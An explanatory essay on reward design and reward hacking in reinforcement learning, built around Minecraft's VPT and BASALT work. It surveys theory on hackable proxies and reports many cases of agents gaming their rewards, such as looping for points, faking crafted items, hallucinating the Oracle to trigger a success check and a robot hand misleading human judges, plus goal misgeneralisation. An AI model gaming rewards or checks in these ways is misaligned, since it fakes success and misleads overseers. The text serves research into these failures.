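The conflict depends on the time limit and the size of the rewards. With a few more minutes, the agent could craft the torches and then dig, since it is rewarded for at most 16 torches. In the MineRL competition, a 20% chance of a diamond was worth about 205 points, so a torch reward would have had to be very large to outweigh it.

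If the designers had rewarded the torches through a potential instead, crafting them would have given 2 points, and the end of the episode would have taken those 2 points away. Digging would then have been the better choice by 0.53 points, whatever value the potential assigned to torches.

### The crafting table left behind

The torches change which policy is best. A reward can also mislead an agent during learning even when the best policy is still the intended one. This appears to happen in Baker and colleagues' example of a deceptive reward, in which an agent leaves its crafting table behind when it digs at once for cobblestone.

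A rough calculation shows that picking up the table is the better policy under VPT's own rewards. If picking it up takes three seconds, or 60 steps, the delay reduces the value of the cobblestone rewards, which total 1 point, by about 0.06 at VPT's discount factor of 0.999. If an agent without a table needs 970 steps to make another, the time human players took to make their first, that delay reduces the value of the stone pickaxe, also worth 1 point, by about 0.62.

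However, an agent that has never made a stone pickaxe has experienced only the 0.06, not the larger loss, so training pushes it towards digging immediately. Once that becomes a habit, the agent seldom has a crafting table and cobblestone at the same time, which it would need to discover the pickaxe.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes using a reward function to define a task from using it to lay a trail of "bread crumbs" that makes the task easier to learn. VPT's cobblestone reward doesn't change the definition of the task, but it draws the agent away from its crafting table. Adding a potential that falls when the agent walks away from its table would penalise leaving immediately, without changing the best policy. Baker and colleagues did not need this in the end. Their agent had first learned from videos of human players, and after reinforcement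 learning it would return to crafting tables it had placed earlier.

### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

Potential-based bonuses are guaranteed not to change the best behaviour, but they are meant for designers who already have the right reward and only want to speed up learning. Often the designer has only a proxy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether a proxy can differ from the true reward and still be safe.

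Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In words, switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no pair of policies does this, the rewards are unhackable. The invented choice between torches and a diamond gives such a pair, with VPT's rewards as the proxy and diamonds as the true reward.

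Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 point for each room cleaned. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen, the pair of rewards is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy gives 1 point for the attic and none for the other rooms, the pair is hackable. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both rewards, while cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward.

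The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, so it has only eight policies. But most trained agents choose actions with some probability, and designers can shift those probabilities by tiny amounts. The main theorem puts a stricter limit on such agents' rewards. It applies to any set containing a policy and all sufficiently small adjustments to its action probabilities. On such a set, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or at least one is the same for every policy. An unhackable proxy is therefore either equivalent to the true reward or useless. Potential-based bonuses are unhackable because they produce an equivalent reward.

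A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each combination of state and action. Each weight is how often the policy is expected to produce that combination, with later occurrences counting for less. If two reward functions differ in any way that affects how they rank policies, some small change to these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other.

For example, suppose the true reward is 1 for a diamond, and the proxy adds 0.001 for crafting torches. One policy finds a diamond in 20% of episodes and never crafts torches. Another finds one in 19.99% and always crafts them. The first has the higher expected true reward (0.2 versus 0.1999), but the second has the higher expected proxy reward (0.2009 versus 0.2).

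This pair of reward functions is hackable, yet the harm is one diamond in 10,000 episodes, so a designer can infer little from hackability alone about how bad things will get. Hackability also doesn't mean that anything will go wrong, because the definition counts any pair of policies, including pairs that training would never produce. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict, and suggest versions that ignore small losses or account for how likely training is to reach each policy.

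Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies when we consider only policies within any fixed distance of the best proxy score, or only policies that are almost but not quite deterministic. For a finite list of policies, however, they showed that every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither equivalent to it nor constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this second theorem also requires that the policies' visit frequencies not all lie on a single line. A list of just two policies fails this condition, and the theorem does not hold for it because any two rewards that distinguish the policies rank them either the same way or in opposite ways.

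The same paper proves a similar result for agents that practise inside a learned model of the game, as Dreamer does. Even with a perfect reward function, errors in the model can make the worse of two policies look better. For large sets of policies, this is essentially unavoidable unless the model ranks all policies correctly or does not rank them at all. The paper offers a partial remedy, a planning horizon within which the errors stay below a chosen size.

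A proxy reward cannot guarantee its own safety, so designers need other safeguards. Skalse and colleagues recommend restricting the possible policies or limiting how hard training optimises, and checking a trained policy before using it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restricts the set of policies. It compares only the policy that is best under its current reward with a trusted reference policy, and proves that the pair of rewards is not hackable relative to those two. This is far weaker than safety across all policies, but it addresses a practical concern for designers, which is whether the new policy is worse than the one they had.

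### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Even when the designer knows exactly which behaviour is acceptable, there may be no Markov reward function that singles it out. A task can be stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take through the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that, for each of these, some combinations of task and environment have no suitable Markov reward.

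One example is an agent on a grid that may pick any direction but must always move in that direction. Going north everywhere is acceptable, and so is going east everywhere, but switching between them is not. If the state is only the agent's position, the reward cannot depend on which way the agent moved before, and no reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all others.

A smaller case, adapted from another of their examples, shows the arithmetic. An agent always passes two chests and must open exactly one of them. Nothing in the state records whether it opened the first. Let $x_o$ and $x_l$ be the rewards for opening and leaving the first chest, and $y_o$ and $y_l$ those for the second. The two acceptable policies earn $x_o + y_l$ and $x_l + y_o$, and the two unacceptable ones earn $x_o + y_o$ and $x_l + y_l$. But

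$$(x_o + y_l) + (x_l + y_o) = (x_o + y_o) + (x_l + y_l)$$

so both acceptable policies cannot earn more than both unacceptable ones.

Adding the missing fact to the state solves the problem. If the state records whether the agent opened the first chest, the reward can give 1 point at the second chest for the correct choice. Dreamer's record of past inventory works the same way. But the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, which is one reason Abel and colleagues study rewards that ignore history.

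Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets without one rose as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. A ranking of policies is even harder to express with a reward. In a world with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings.

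Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. It needs a complete description of a finite environment, so it can't be used for Minecraft in practice. They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having a single reward that works in all of them. This result matters more for a game that creates a new world in every episode.

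#### Later answers

How serious these limits are depends on what counts as expressing a task. If the designer wants one particular deterministic policy that needs no memory, a reward always exists. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs one by giving +1 whenever the agent does what that policy would do and −1 otherwise. But a designer who could write this reward would already have the policy, so they would not need to train anything.

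Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue that a reward should rank all policies correctly, because training in complex environments rarely finds the best one. By that standard, they show that Markov rewards fail for most tasks of three common kinds:

- **Several goals at once.** A single reward can combine goals only by giving each a fixed weight and adding them up. It cannot in general express "protect the village first, and collect diamonds only as a tie-breaker".
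- **Caution.** A designer may prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, but training on expected return favours the gamble, which is worth 5.5 on average. Changing the rewards to build in the usual kinds of risk aversion does not work in general.
- **Keeping options open.** An instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. A miner who should always have a way back to the surface has a task of this kind.

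Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of some reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions on preferences under which this is true, rather than confirming or refuting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises these conditions as the four standard axioms of expected utility theory plus a fifth, and concludes that a reward cannot represent goals that are impossible to compare with or trade against each other.

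None of this explains why the village house is so hard to specify. Abel and colleagues' algorithm only works if the designer can say which policies are acceptable, and nobody has managed to write that down for the house.

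## What have agents done instead of the intended task?

Researchers have seen many real cases of agents doing something other than the intended task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people who built them. Most are new, first-hand accounts from the scientists involved. Because the team asked for surprises, the collection is good evidence that they can happen but doesn't reliably show how often they do.

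In some cases the reward measured the wrong thing. In others it measured something sensible, but the software checked for it incorrectly. Some agents learned the wrong behaviour even though the reward had no obvious fault.

### Rewards that measured the wrong thing

In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei at OpenAI described the best-known early case, an agent that their team had trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players try to finish ahead of the other boats, but the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The team used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored 20 percent more than human players on average.

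This is the same kind of loop as placing a log and picking it up again. Dharna and colleagues point out that nobody could have found the problem by studying the reward function alone. If the targets had been laid out differently, or the course had no lagoon, rewarding the same score might have produced a decent racer.

#### Enemies worth keeping alive

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) presents a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separate agent controls each unit of one army. The intended task is to win as many battles as possible. The default reward gives points for damage dealt and for each enemy killed, with a bonus for winning. Some enemies are Protoss, a race whose shields absorb damage and slowly recharge.

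Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to exploit these shields. They let a Protoss unit's shield recover and then damaged it again, when they could have finished the unit off.

*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by a separate team, records how the same behaviour developed in a battle between three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and five Zealots, which are stronger at close range. After a short period of training, the agents won almost every time. Later in training, the average return rose quickly while the win rate fell and became unstable. A researcher who plotted only the return would have thought training was going well. The team could see the problem because the game also records who won, but a designer working on a fuzzy task has no such second measure to check.

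Dharna and colleagues report that the exploit has since been patched. A potential-based bonus would also have prevented it. If the potential falls whenever an enemy's shield grows back, the agent loses as much from the regrowth as it gains from the next round of damage. The benchmark's other built-in reward, +1 for winning and −1 for losing, gives nothing for damage, but it is sparse.

#### Watching the flowers

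Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, in which a player may take tens of thousands of actions before earning a badge. He wanted the agent to explore the map, so he rewarded it for seeing new screens. The program saved shrunken screenshots and gave the agent a reward whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them.

This worked at first, and the agent soon left the room where the game starts. Then it stopped in one part of the first town, where the screen showed animated water, flowers and people walking about. Their movements kept producing screens that the program counted as new, so the agent could earn reward more easily there than by walking to the next town. Whidden raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be to count as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

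The reward was meant to measure new places but measured new images instead. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, in which an agent rewarded for novelty can get stuck in front of anything that keeps changing unpredictably. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent given only facts such as "there are flowers here" would not have got stuck this way, but they suspect it might find another source of endless novelty.

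#### Staying upstairs in NetHack

NetHack, first released in 1987, is a dungeon exploration game. The player has to go down through around 50 levels, fetch an amulet and bring it back out, which players call ascending. The dungeon is different in every game, and a player whose character dies has to start over.

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports on a competition to write or train a program that could win NetHack by ascending. The organizers ranked entries by number of ascensions, then by median game score, then by mean score. No entry came close to ascending, so the median score decided the ranking.

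The score rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold and reaches deeper levels, so good play usually raises it, but the connection is loose. Players who ascend score 6.98 million on average, yet a player can ascend with 12,200, and some experts try to ascend with the lowest score they can.

Several entries kept their characters on the top levels of the dungeon, where the monsters are weaker. Some also ended a game once its score had passed a certain point. The use of the median score helps to explain both habits. Every entry had to play all of the game's roles, from sturdy Valkyries to feeble Tourists, and could raise its median by helping the weak characters do a little better, but not by improving games already above the median. Weak characters last longer if they never meet a dangerous monster. However, characters that don't explore find little food and may starve, which Hambro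 and colleagues think contributed to the large number of deaths from hunger.

Dharna and colleagues describe this camping as learned behaviour, which seems only partly right, because people wrote much of it by hand. The top three entries were hand-coded bots with no neural network. The best entry in the neural category, one of those that mostly stayed on the first level, used a trained network for fighting and hand-written rules for eating, exploring and managing its inventory. Hambro and colleagues call the restriction to the top levels intentional, and write that many teams "indulged in strategies" that raised the score at the expense of progress. So at least some of the reward hacking here was done by the contestants, who evidently responded to a flawed measure much as a training procedure does.

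The winning bot's median score was 5,300, only just above what the game's players consider a beginner's score. For future competitions, Hambro and colleagues suggest a measure based on recorded achievements, in effect a list of milestones like those for the Minecraft diamond.

The NetHack score can also encourage an agent to kill its own pet. A character starts with a pet, usually a kitten or a little dog, which helps it fight. Killing the pet earns points and stops the pet from killing monsters that the agent could have killed for points. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) found that an agent trained on the score killed its pet 99.4 percent of the time.

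### Programs that detected success where there was none

In the VPT project, a reward for having an item in the inventory went wrong, even though this kind of reward looks about as safe as any.

#### Phantom crafting in Minecraft

The intended task was to make a diamond pickaxe, and the agent received a reward for each item it obtained on the way. To craft an item in Minecraft, a player normally clicks on its recipe in a menu called the recipe book, waits for the ingredients to move into the crafting grid, and takes out the finished item. Dharna and colleagues report that the agent learned to click on a recipe and close the inventory before the grid had filled, and that the chosen item appeared in the inventory anyway.

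The item only appeared to exist. The agent had spent no materials, the game had recorded no crafting, and the agent could not use the item. But the reward function counted it as obtained and rewarded the agent.

This stopped the agent's progress. A phantom crafting table, for example, earns the agent 1 point, but the agent can't put it on the ground, so it can't make a wooden pickaxe or any of the later items. The reward function gives points for only one crafting table per episode, so after a phantom has earned them, a real table presumably earns nothing by itself. Its value would then come only from the later items, and the agent can't learn that value in training until it has made them. The same is true of the crafting table that an agent leaves behind to dig for cobblestone.

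The exploit appeared when the team started reinforcement learning from the VPT foundation model, a network that Baker and colleagues had trained to imitate players in about 70,000 hours of online video. It did not appear when they started from the early-game model, the same network trained further on videos with descriptions such as "new world" or "let's play episode 1", which mostly show the first minutes of a game.

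Dharna and colleagues offer an explanation, which they consider a hypothesis. In the first minutes of a game, people repeatedly gather wood and properly make tables and simple tools. A model with extra training on those minutes is more likely to do the same, so it gets real tables and goes on to earn the rewards that tables make possible. The wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone pickaxe and furnace are worth 4 points in total. Once an agent collects these regularly, an episode in which it settles for a phantom table has a lower return, so training makes it less likely to use the trick.

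The original measurements fit this account. Before any reinforcement learning, the foundation model made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the people Baker and colleagues hired made 5.44. The early-game model made 2.5 times as many tables as the foundation model and 6.1 times as many planks.

The effect of phantom crafting on training is less clear. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers believe it was the main reason an agent trained from the foundation model failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe. But Baker and colleagues reported in 2022 that their agent trained from the foundation model learned everything up to furnaces and iron ore. No recipe produces iron ore, and a player needs a stone pickaxe to mine it, so that agent must have made real tables and pickaxes. Its average reward reached about 13, compared with 25 for the agent trained from the early-game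 model. Baker and colleagues attributed its failure to the foundation model being very unlikely to attempt smelting. Their description of the run does not mention phantom items. Perhaps the two accounts refer to different runs. Jeff Clune worked on both papers, so the exploit itself is not in doubt, but it may explain an early setback better than it explains the published result.

Starting from the early-game model avoided the exploit but did not fix the reward function. A direct fix would have been to reward crafted items only when the game recorded a crafting event, since the phantom items never produced one. Logs and ore would have needed a separate check.

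#### Hallucinating the Oracle

One of the standard tasks for NetHack agents is to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in one branch of the dungeon. The program gives the agent 50 points when it reaches her and nothing before that. Until 2023, no method had made meaningful progress on this task without recordings of human play.

Klissarov and colleagues added a second reward, derived from a language model. NetHack prints short messages during play, such as "The door opens." The team showed pairs of these messages to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and asked which was the better sign of progress. They trained a small network to give higher numbers to the messages Llama 2 chose, and gave the agent these numbers as reward while it played. The reward for a message fell each time it came up again in an episode, with the second occurrence worth an eighth of the first.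 When they removed this rule, agents got stuck in endless loops, because Llama 2 tended to choose messages about weapons and armour, which the agents had no action for using.

With both rewards together, the agent completed the Oracle task in about 30 percent of episodes, according to the 2023 paper. Dharna and colleagues give 40 percent. Either rate would have been a breakthrough if the agent had done the task as intended, but it almost never left the first level.

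It had learned to do the following:

1. Stay alive, often for thousands of turns, until a yellow mould turns up. This is one of hundreds of kinds of monster in the game.
2. Kill the mould and eat its corpse, which makes the character hallucinate. Every monster now appears on the screen as some other creature, and its appearance keeps changing.
3. Find another monster and stay close to it without attacking, even if it attacks first.
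4. Survive until the monster happens to look like the Oracle.

The program that checked for success looked for the Oracle's symbol next to the agent. While the character was hallucinating, anything could appear as that symbol, so the program marked the task complete even when the agent hadn't reached the Oracle.

Klissarov and colleagues fixed the task by counting success only if the character is not hallucinating, and named the new version "oracle-sober". An agent with both rewards still made progress on it, but succeeded less often than on the original task.

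Neither reward produced the trick by itself. An agent trained only on the 50 points never discovered it, and one trained only on the language model's preferences played fairly sensibly. The second agent fought more monsters, lived longer and scored higher than an agent trained on the score, and it killed its pet only 33 percent of the time. Klissarov and colleagues call the combined effect "misalignment by composition". The agent learned to fight and survive from the language model's reward, and it needs both skills to live long enough to meet a yellow mould.

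The outcome also depended on wording. When the team rephrased their instructions to the language model without really changing the meaning, the resulting agent went down into the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. The checking program had the same flaw in both cases, and a designer couldn't have told from the instructions which version would lead an agent to find it. Dharna and colleagues conclude that a task may still have exploits even if earlier methods found none. A stronger method may reach parts of the game that earlier ones didn't.

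#### Letting someone else win

Agents in the StarCraft II battles also found an unintended way to win. Jakob Foerster recalls that in the first experiments without extra rewards for damage, the rewards went up and training appeared to be going as planned. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the units had learned to run out of the area in which the agents could control them. The game's built-in computer player then took over and was good enough to win the fight.

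The program detected a real victory but did not check who had won. The designers changed what happened at the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer step in.

A similar thing happened in a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI built in a physics simulator. The hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight, and the researchers hoped to see clever uses of the blocks and ramps. In an early version, the playing field had no edge, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers enclosed the field and added a penalty for leaving it. Later, the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground.

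Dharna and colleagues class both cases as faults in the environment, since the rewards for winning and for staying hidden were reasonable. They admit that the boundary between environment faults and reward faults is fuzzy, because the reward and the rules of the game together define the task. The difficulty remains when people judge the agent's behavior. One robot hand moved between an object and the camera, which convinced human judges that it was grasping the object.

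### Failures with no obvious fault in the reward

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets 1 point for reaching a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

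Here the reward and the program that detected the coin were both correct, but "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favour the first over the second. This is called goal misgeneralisation. In a new situation, the agent keeps its skills but uses them for something other than the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end.

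More varied training reduces the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that when the coin appeared anywhere in the last 20 percent of the training levels, the agent learned to collect it wherever it was.

A designer who only counts coins might not notice that anything is wrong, because an agent running through a narrow level bumps into many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a normally trained agent got the coin in 59 percent of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent, and the small difference could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. The same paper describes an agent that kept learning in the test levels without receiving rewards there. This agent turned back for the coin in a situation where the normally trained agent stayed stuck at the end of the level.

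An agent can also learn the wrong thing because it practises in a faulty copy of the game. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to predict what happens in the shooting game Doom, then trained an agent entirely inside these predictions. The agent was supposed to learn to survive monsters that throw fireballs, but it found a way of moving that kept the predicted monsters from shooting. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved in a way that made it disappear. These movements don't work in the real game because they relied on errors in the network's predictions.

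#### Retraining a Minecraft agent

Researchers could identify the cause in the CoinRun and Doom cases, but the cause is less clear in three small experiments in which a team of students retrained agents from the VPT project for new tasks in Minecraft.

| Task | Starting policy | Rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive and explore | VPT's diamond-pickaxe agent | 0.0002 per step alive; 2 per new 4×4 patch of ground; 100 per new type of landscape; −2 per point of damage; −300 for dying | Travelled better and avoided more dangers than before |
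| Collect items | VPT's diamond-pickaxe agent | 1 for common items such as dirt; 5 for items such as coal or planks; 25 for rarer ones | Gathered items, but died of hunger or at night |
| Make an iron sword | VPT's early-game model | Payments for the sword's materials, in five phases; −0.1 per step; −50 for dying | No meaningful progress |

Of the three agents, only the survival agent succeeded. The students report that it learned to avoid monsters, drowning and falls, although they did not evaluate it thoroughly. They started 70 percent of its episodes at night, because agents die more often in the dark and would get too little practice at night if they restarted by day after each death.

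Judging by the reward values, the agent seems to have been mainly an explorer. Staying alive for ten minutes, or 12,000 steps, earned 2.4 points, only slightly more than stepping onto one new patch of ground. The penalty for dying equaled the reward for 150 new patches, or a straight walk of 600 blocks. Digging a hole and sitting in it until morning is a good way to survive a night in Minecraft, but it would have earned the agent almost nothing.

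In the item-collection experiment, the students deliberately gave no reward for survival. A dead agent collects nothing, so they wanted to see whether the agent would learn to eat and take shelter to collect more, but it did not. One reason may be the discount factor. If the students kept VPT's value of 0.999, items collected five minutes later counted for about a quarter of 1 percent of their value, so starving in five minutes' time would barely reduce the agent's discounted reward. The students themselves point to the policy they started from, which could gather and craft but had hardly any habits of eating or building shelters for the reward to strengthen.

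The failure to make an iron sword is the most puzzling, because making one takes many of the same steps as making a diamond pickaxe. The students tried a wide range of training settings, but each time the agent either kept behaving as before or deteriorated into random wandering.

#### An inherited goal, or too little training?

The students' explanation is that the network had become a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that pursues a goal of its own, which may differ from the reward used to train it. On this view, the VPT network had acquired the goal of acting like the players in its videos and kept pursuing it whatever the new rewards were.

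That is possible, but there are simpler explanations. One is that the training was short. Each of the five phases lasted 10,000 steps, a little over eight minutes of play. Even if each of the ten copies of the game running at once got 10,000 steps per phase, the total was 500,000 steps. Baker and colleagues used 16.8 billion to train their diamond-pickaxe agent. A network that has barely been trained on a new task will mostly do what it did before, whether or not it has goals.

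Poor exploration would have made this worse, since the students admit that their agent was very unlikely to find the necessary steps by chance.

The students also used a KL penalty in training, which penalizes the agent for behaving differently from a reference policy, here the policy from the previous phase. This is meant to keep the agent from forgetting what it has learned. Baker and colleagues had used one for the same reason, and when they removed it, their agent never got beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. They believe that while the agent was learning to chop wood, it forgot the skills it had learned from videos and would need later, before those skills could earn any reward.

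They also found that if the penalty was too strong, the agent could not learn to maximise the reward, and if it was too weak, the agent forgot what it knew. They settled on starting with a fairly strong penalty and reducing it slightly after every round of training. The students' two outcomes, an agent that stuck to its old behaviour and an agent that wandered at random, look very much like these two errors. The training procedure penalised the agent for changing its behaviour, so the first outcome can be explained without an inner goal.

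The sword reward may also have been flawed. It could have given the agent an incentive to die, although the students believed that it encouraged only the current subtask. If death ended an episode and the discount factor was again 0.999, the penalty of 0.1 per step would add up to 100 points over a long life without any other reward, while the penalty for dying at once would be only 50. The students don't report any agents that sought out death, so this probably didn't cause the failure, but it might have caused a different one with longer training.

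Their own survival experiment is also evidence against the explanation that a goal from earlier training was hard to change. The agent in that experiment had been trained first to imitate people and then to make diamond pickaxes, yet it still changed its behaviour. The obvious difference is that it earned 2 points for every few steps over new ground, whereas the sword agent had to complete a long series of actions before it earned any reward.

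The CoinRun agent is a much better candidate than the sword agent for having learned the wrong goal, because it crossed unfamiliar levels skilfully and ran past a coin it could have picked up. But a habit of heading right and dodging obstacles would look the same, so this does not show that the network contains anything like a plan. The sword agent gave even less evidence of a learned goal. To make a case for an inherited goal, the students would have needed to train it enough that it could either imitate people or earn the reward, then test it in new situations where the two call for different actions. They did not run this test, and until somebody does, too little training and a badly tuned penalty are the likelier explanation.

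## Which tasks in an open world resist a written reward altogether?

In most of the failures so far, the designers could have said exactly what counts as success, such as the boat finishing the race or the character reaching the real Oracle. Nobody has managed this for a fuzzy task, and the BASALT competition's organisers picked four such tasks.

### The four BASALT tasks

The organisers described each task in a few sentences of English. In the cave task, the agent starts on a plain and has to find a natural cave. In the waterfall task, it starts in steep hills with two buckets of water and has to make a "beautiful waterfall", then take a "scenic picture" of it, according to *MakeWaterfall*, the task's page on AIcrowd, which hosted the competition. Minecraft has no camera, so the agent throws a snowball, and its view at that moment counts as the picture.

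The other two tasks take place in villages. AIcrowd's *CreateVillageAnimalPen* requires a pen next to one of the houses, with two animals of the same kind inside. It forbids harming the village, such as by taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, or attacking villagers. *BuildVillageHouse* also forbids damage and requires a house that matches the village's style in an appropriate location, such as next to the path. The agent must also give a tour of the house, turning slowly until all the walls and the roof have been in view.

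In all four tasks, throwing a snowball ends the episode, so the agent has to decide when it has finished. People find the tasks fairly easy. In *BEDD*'s recordings, players took an average of one minute to find a cave, 84 seconds for the waterfall, two minutes for the pen and six and a half minutes for the house.

In *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain that they built the competition's tasks around high-level concepts that a program cannot easily identify. They wanted to recreate a situation common outside games, where people can say what they want but find a reward function too hard to write.

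Shah and colleagues also barred contestants from taking extra information from inside the game, even during training. For example, contestants could not read off whether the agent was in a village and use that as a reward. They made this rule because designers usually have no perfect simulator of the real world to read from. The tasks are therefore hard partly because of the rule. With access to every block and animal, a program could probably recognise a closed fence with two cows inside it, though it still couldn't recognise a beautiful waterfall.

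The descriptions also grew longer. In the following year's version, MineRL's documentation forbids digging down from the surface to find a cave. It requires a gate in the animal pen, which most people would include without being told, and it allows the agent to kill other kinds of animals that get in by accident.

### Games that give the goal away

The organisers also chose Minecraft because it reveals less about the goal than Atari games or the Hopper robot do, and they cite experiments that show how those environments reveal it.

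Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on 54 games and simulations, 48 of them Atari games, with no reward except for surprise. A network $f$ predicted what the agent would see next, and the agent's reward was the size of the error:

$$r_t = \left\lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the current screen, $a_t$ is the action, and $\phi$ turns the next screen into a shorter list of numbers. The curious agent outscored a random player in 70 or 75 percent of the Atari games, depending on the choice of $\phi$.

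In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. As bricks disappear, the pattern gets more complicated and harder to predict, so a curious agent gets more reward. When it runs out of lives, it goes back to a full wall of bricks that it has seen many times. The agent therefore learns to keep the ball in play, which also scores points.

Shah and colleagues cite this study as showing that curious agents tend to score highly on Atari, which slightly overstates the results. Beating random play is a weak test, and the curious agent came close to agents trained on the score in only some games. In a few, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, it could do worse than random.

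The end of an episode can also reveal the goal. Burda and colleagues hid it from their agents because a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to get a high score in Breakout. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls over, which is why a constant reward took it to a third of an expert's score. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied a method in which a second network gives each move a number $D$ between 0 and 1, higher if the move looks like an expert's. The agent's reward is $-\log(1-D)$. They left this network untrained, so that $D$ was always 0.5 and every step earned

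$$-\log(1 - 0.5) = \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

With this reward, the robot reached about 1,000 points per episode and even beat an agent trained directly to copy the expert's actions.

The same formula failed completely on a task with the opposite structure, in which a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible. This time the second network was trained on 600 demonstrations. Because the reward could never be negative, the agent could collect more of it by delaying the end of the episode.

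Throwing a snowball ends the episode in the BASALT tasks, so a constant reward would be useless. The best policy would be never to throw it if the reward were positive, and to throw it at once if the reward were negative. A curiosity-driven agent would probably wander into a cave eventually, but it would not be rewarded for ending the episode there.

### Trying to write a reward for the house

The following attempt is an illustration, and its bad behaviours are invented, not observed in any trained agent. To make the designer's task as easy as possible, suppose the program can read every block in the game and has a record of which ones the agent placed.

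*BEDD* uses right mouse clicks as a rough measure of blocks placed, and a typical house takes about 180. Suppose an agent building a house earns 1/180 of a point for each placed block still standing at the end, up to 1 point. It can earn the whole point by repeatedly jumping and placing a block under its feet until it stands on a pillar 180 blocks high. *BEDD* warns against training on such counts for this reason. They rise when people build houses, but they don't measure what the blocks form.

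The program can check whether the agent is in an enclosed space by starting from the air around it and spreading to neighbouring air blocks. If the program runs out of air blocks before it reaches the outdoors, the space is enclosed and the agent earns another point. An agent could earn this point by digging into a hillside and plugging the hole behind it. If the designer also requires the agent to have placed the walls and roof itself, it can build a dirt box around itself with no way out. The box still earns the point because the designer took it for granted that people need to get in and out of a house.

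The program gives a third point for an enclosure with a door. The agent's dirt box stands in the middle of the village path, and the agent adds a door that faces a cliff. Every part of the house is now present, but the program has no information about the surroundings, which determine whether a door or a location is suitable.

**Matching materials.** Let $p_i$ be the share of block type $i$ in the village's houses at the start, and $q_i$ its share in the new house. The program gives up to 1 point for similarity:

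$$M = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lvert p_i - q_i \rvert$$

Suppose the village houses are 50% cobblestone, 30% planks and 20% logs. A hollow cube with the same proportions of blocks, placed at random, gets $M = 1$. A handsome house with 40% cobblestone, 40% planks and 20% logs gets only 0.9. A person judging style would choose the house, because a building's style depends mostly on how its materials are arranged.

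**A penalty for changes to the village.** The designer now subtracts 0.1 for every block of the village, including its ground, that differs from the start. With $B$, $E$ and $D$ for the points for blocks, enclosure and door, and $V$ for the number of changed blocks, the whole reward is

$$R = B + E + D + M - 0.1\,V$$

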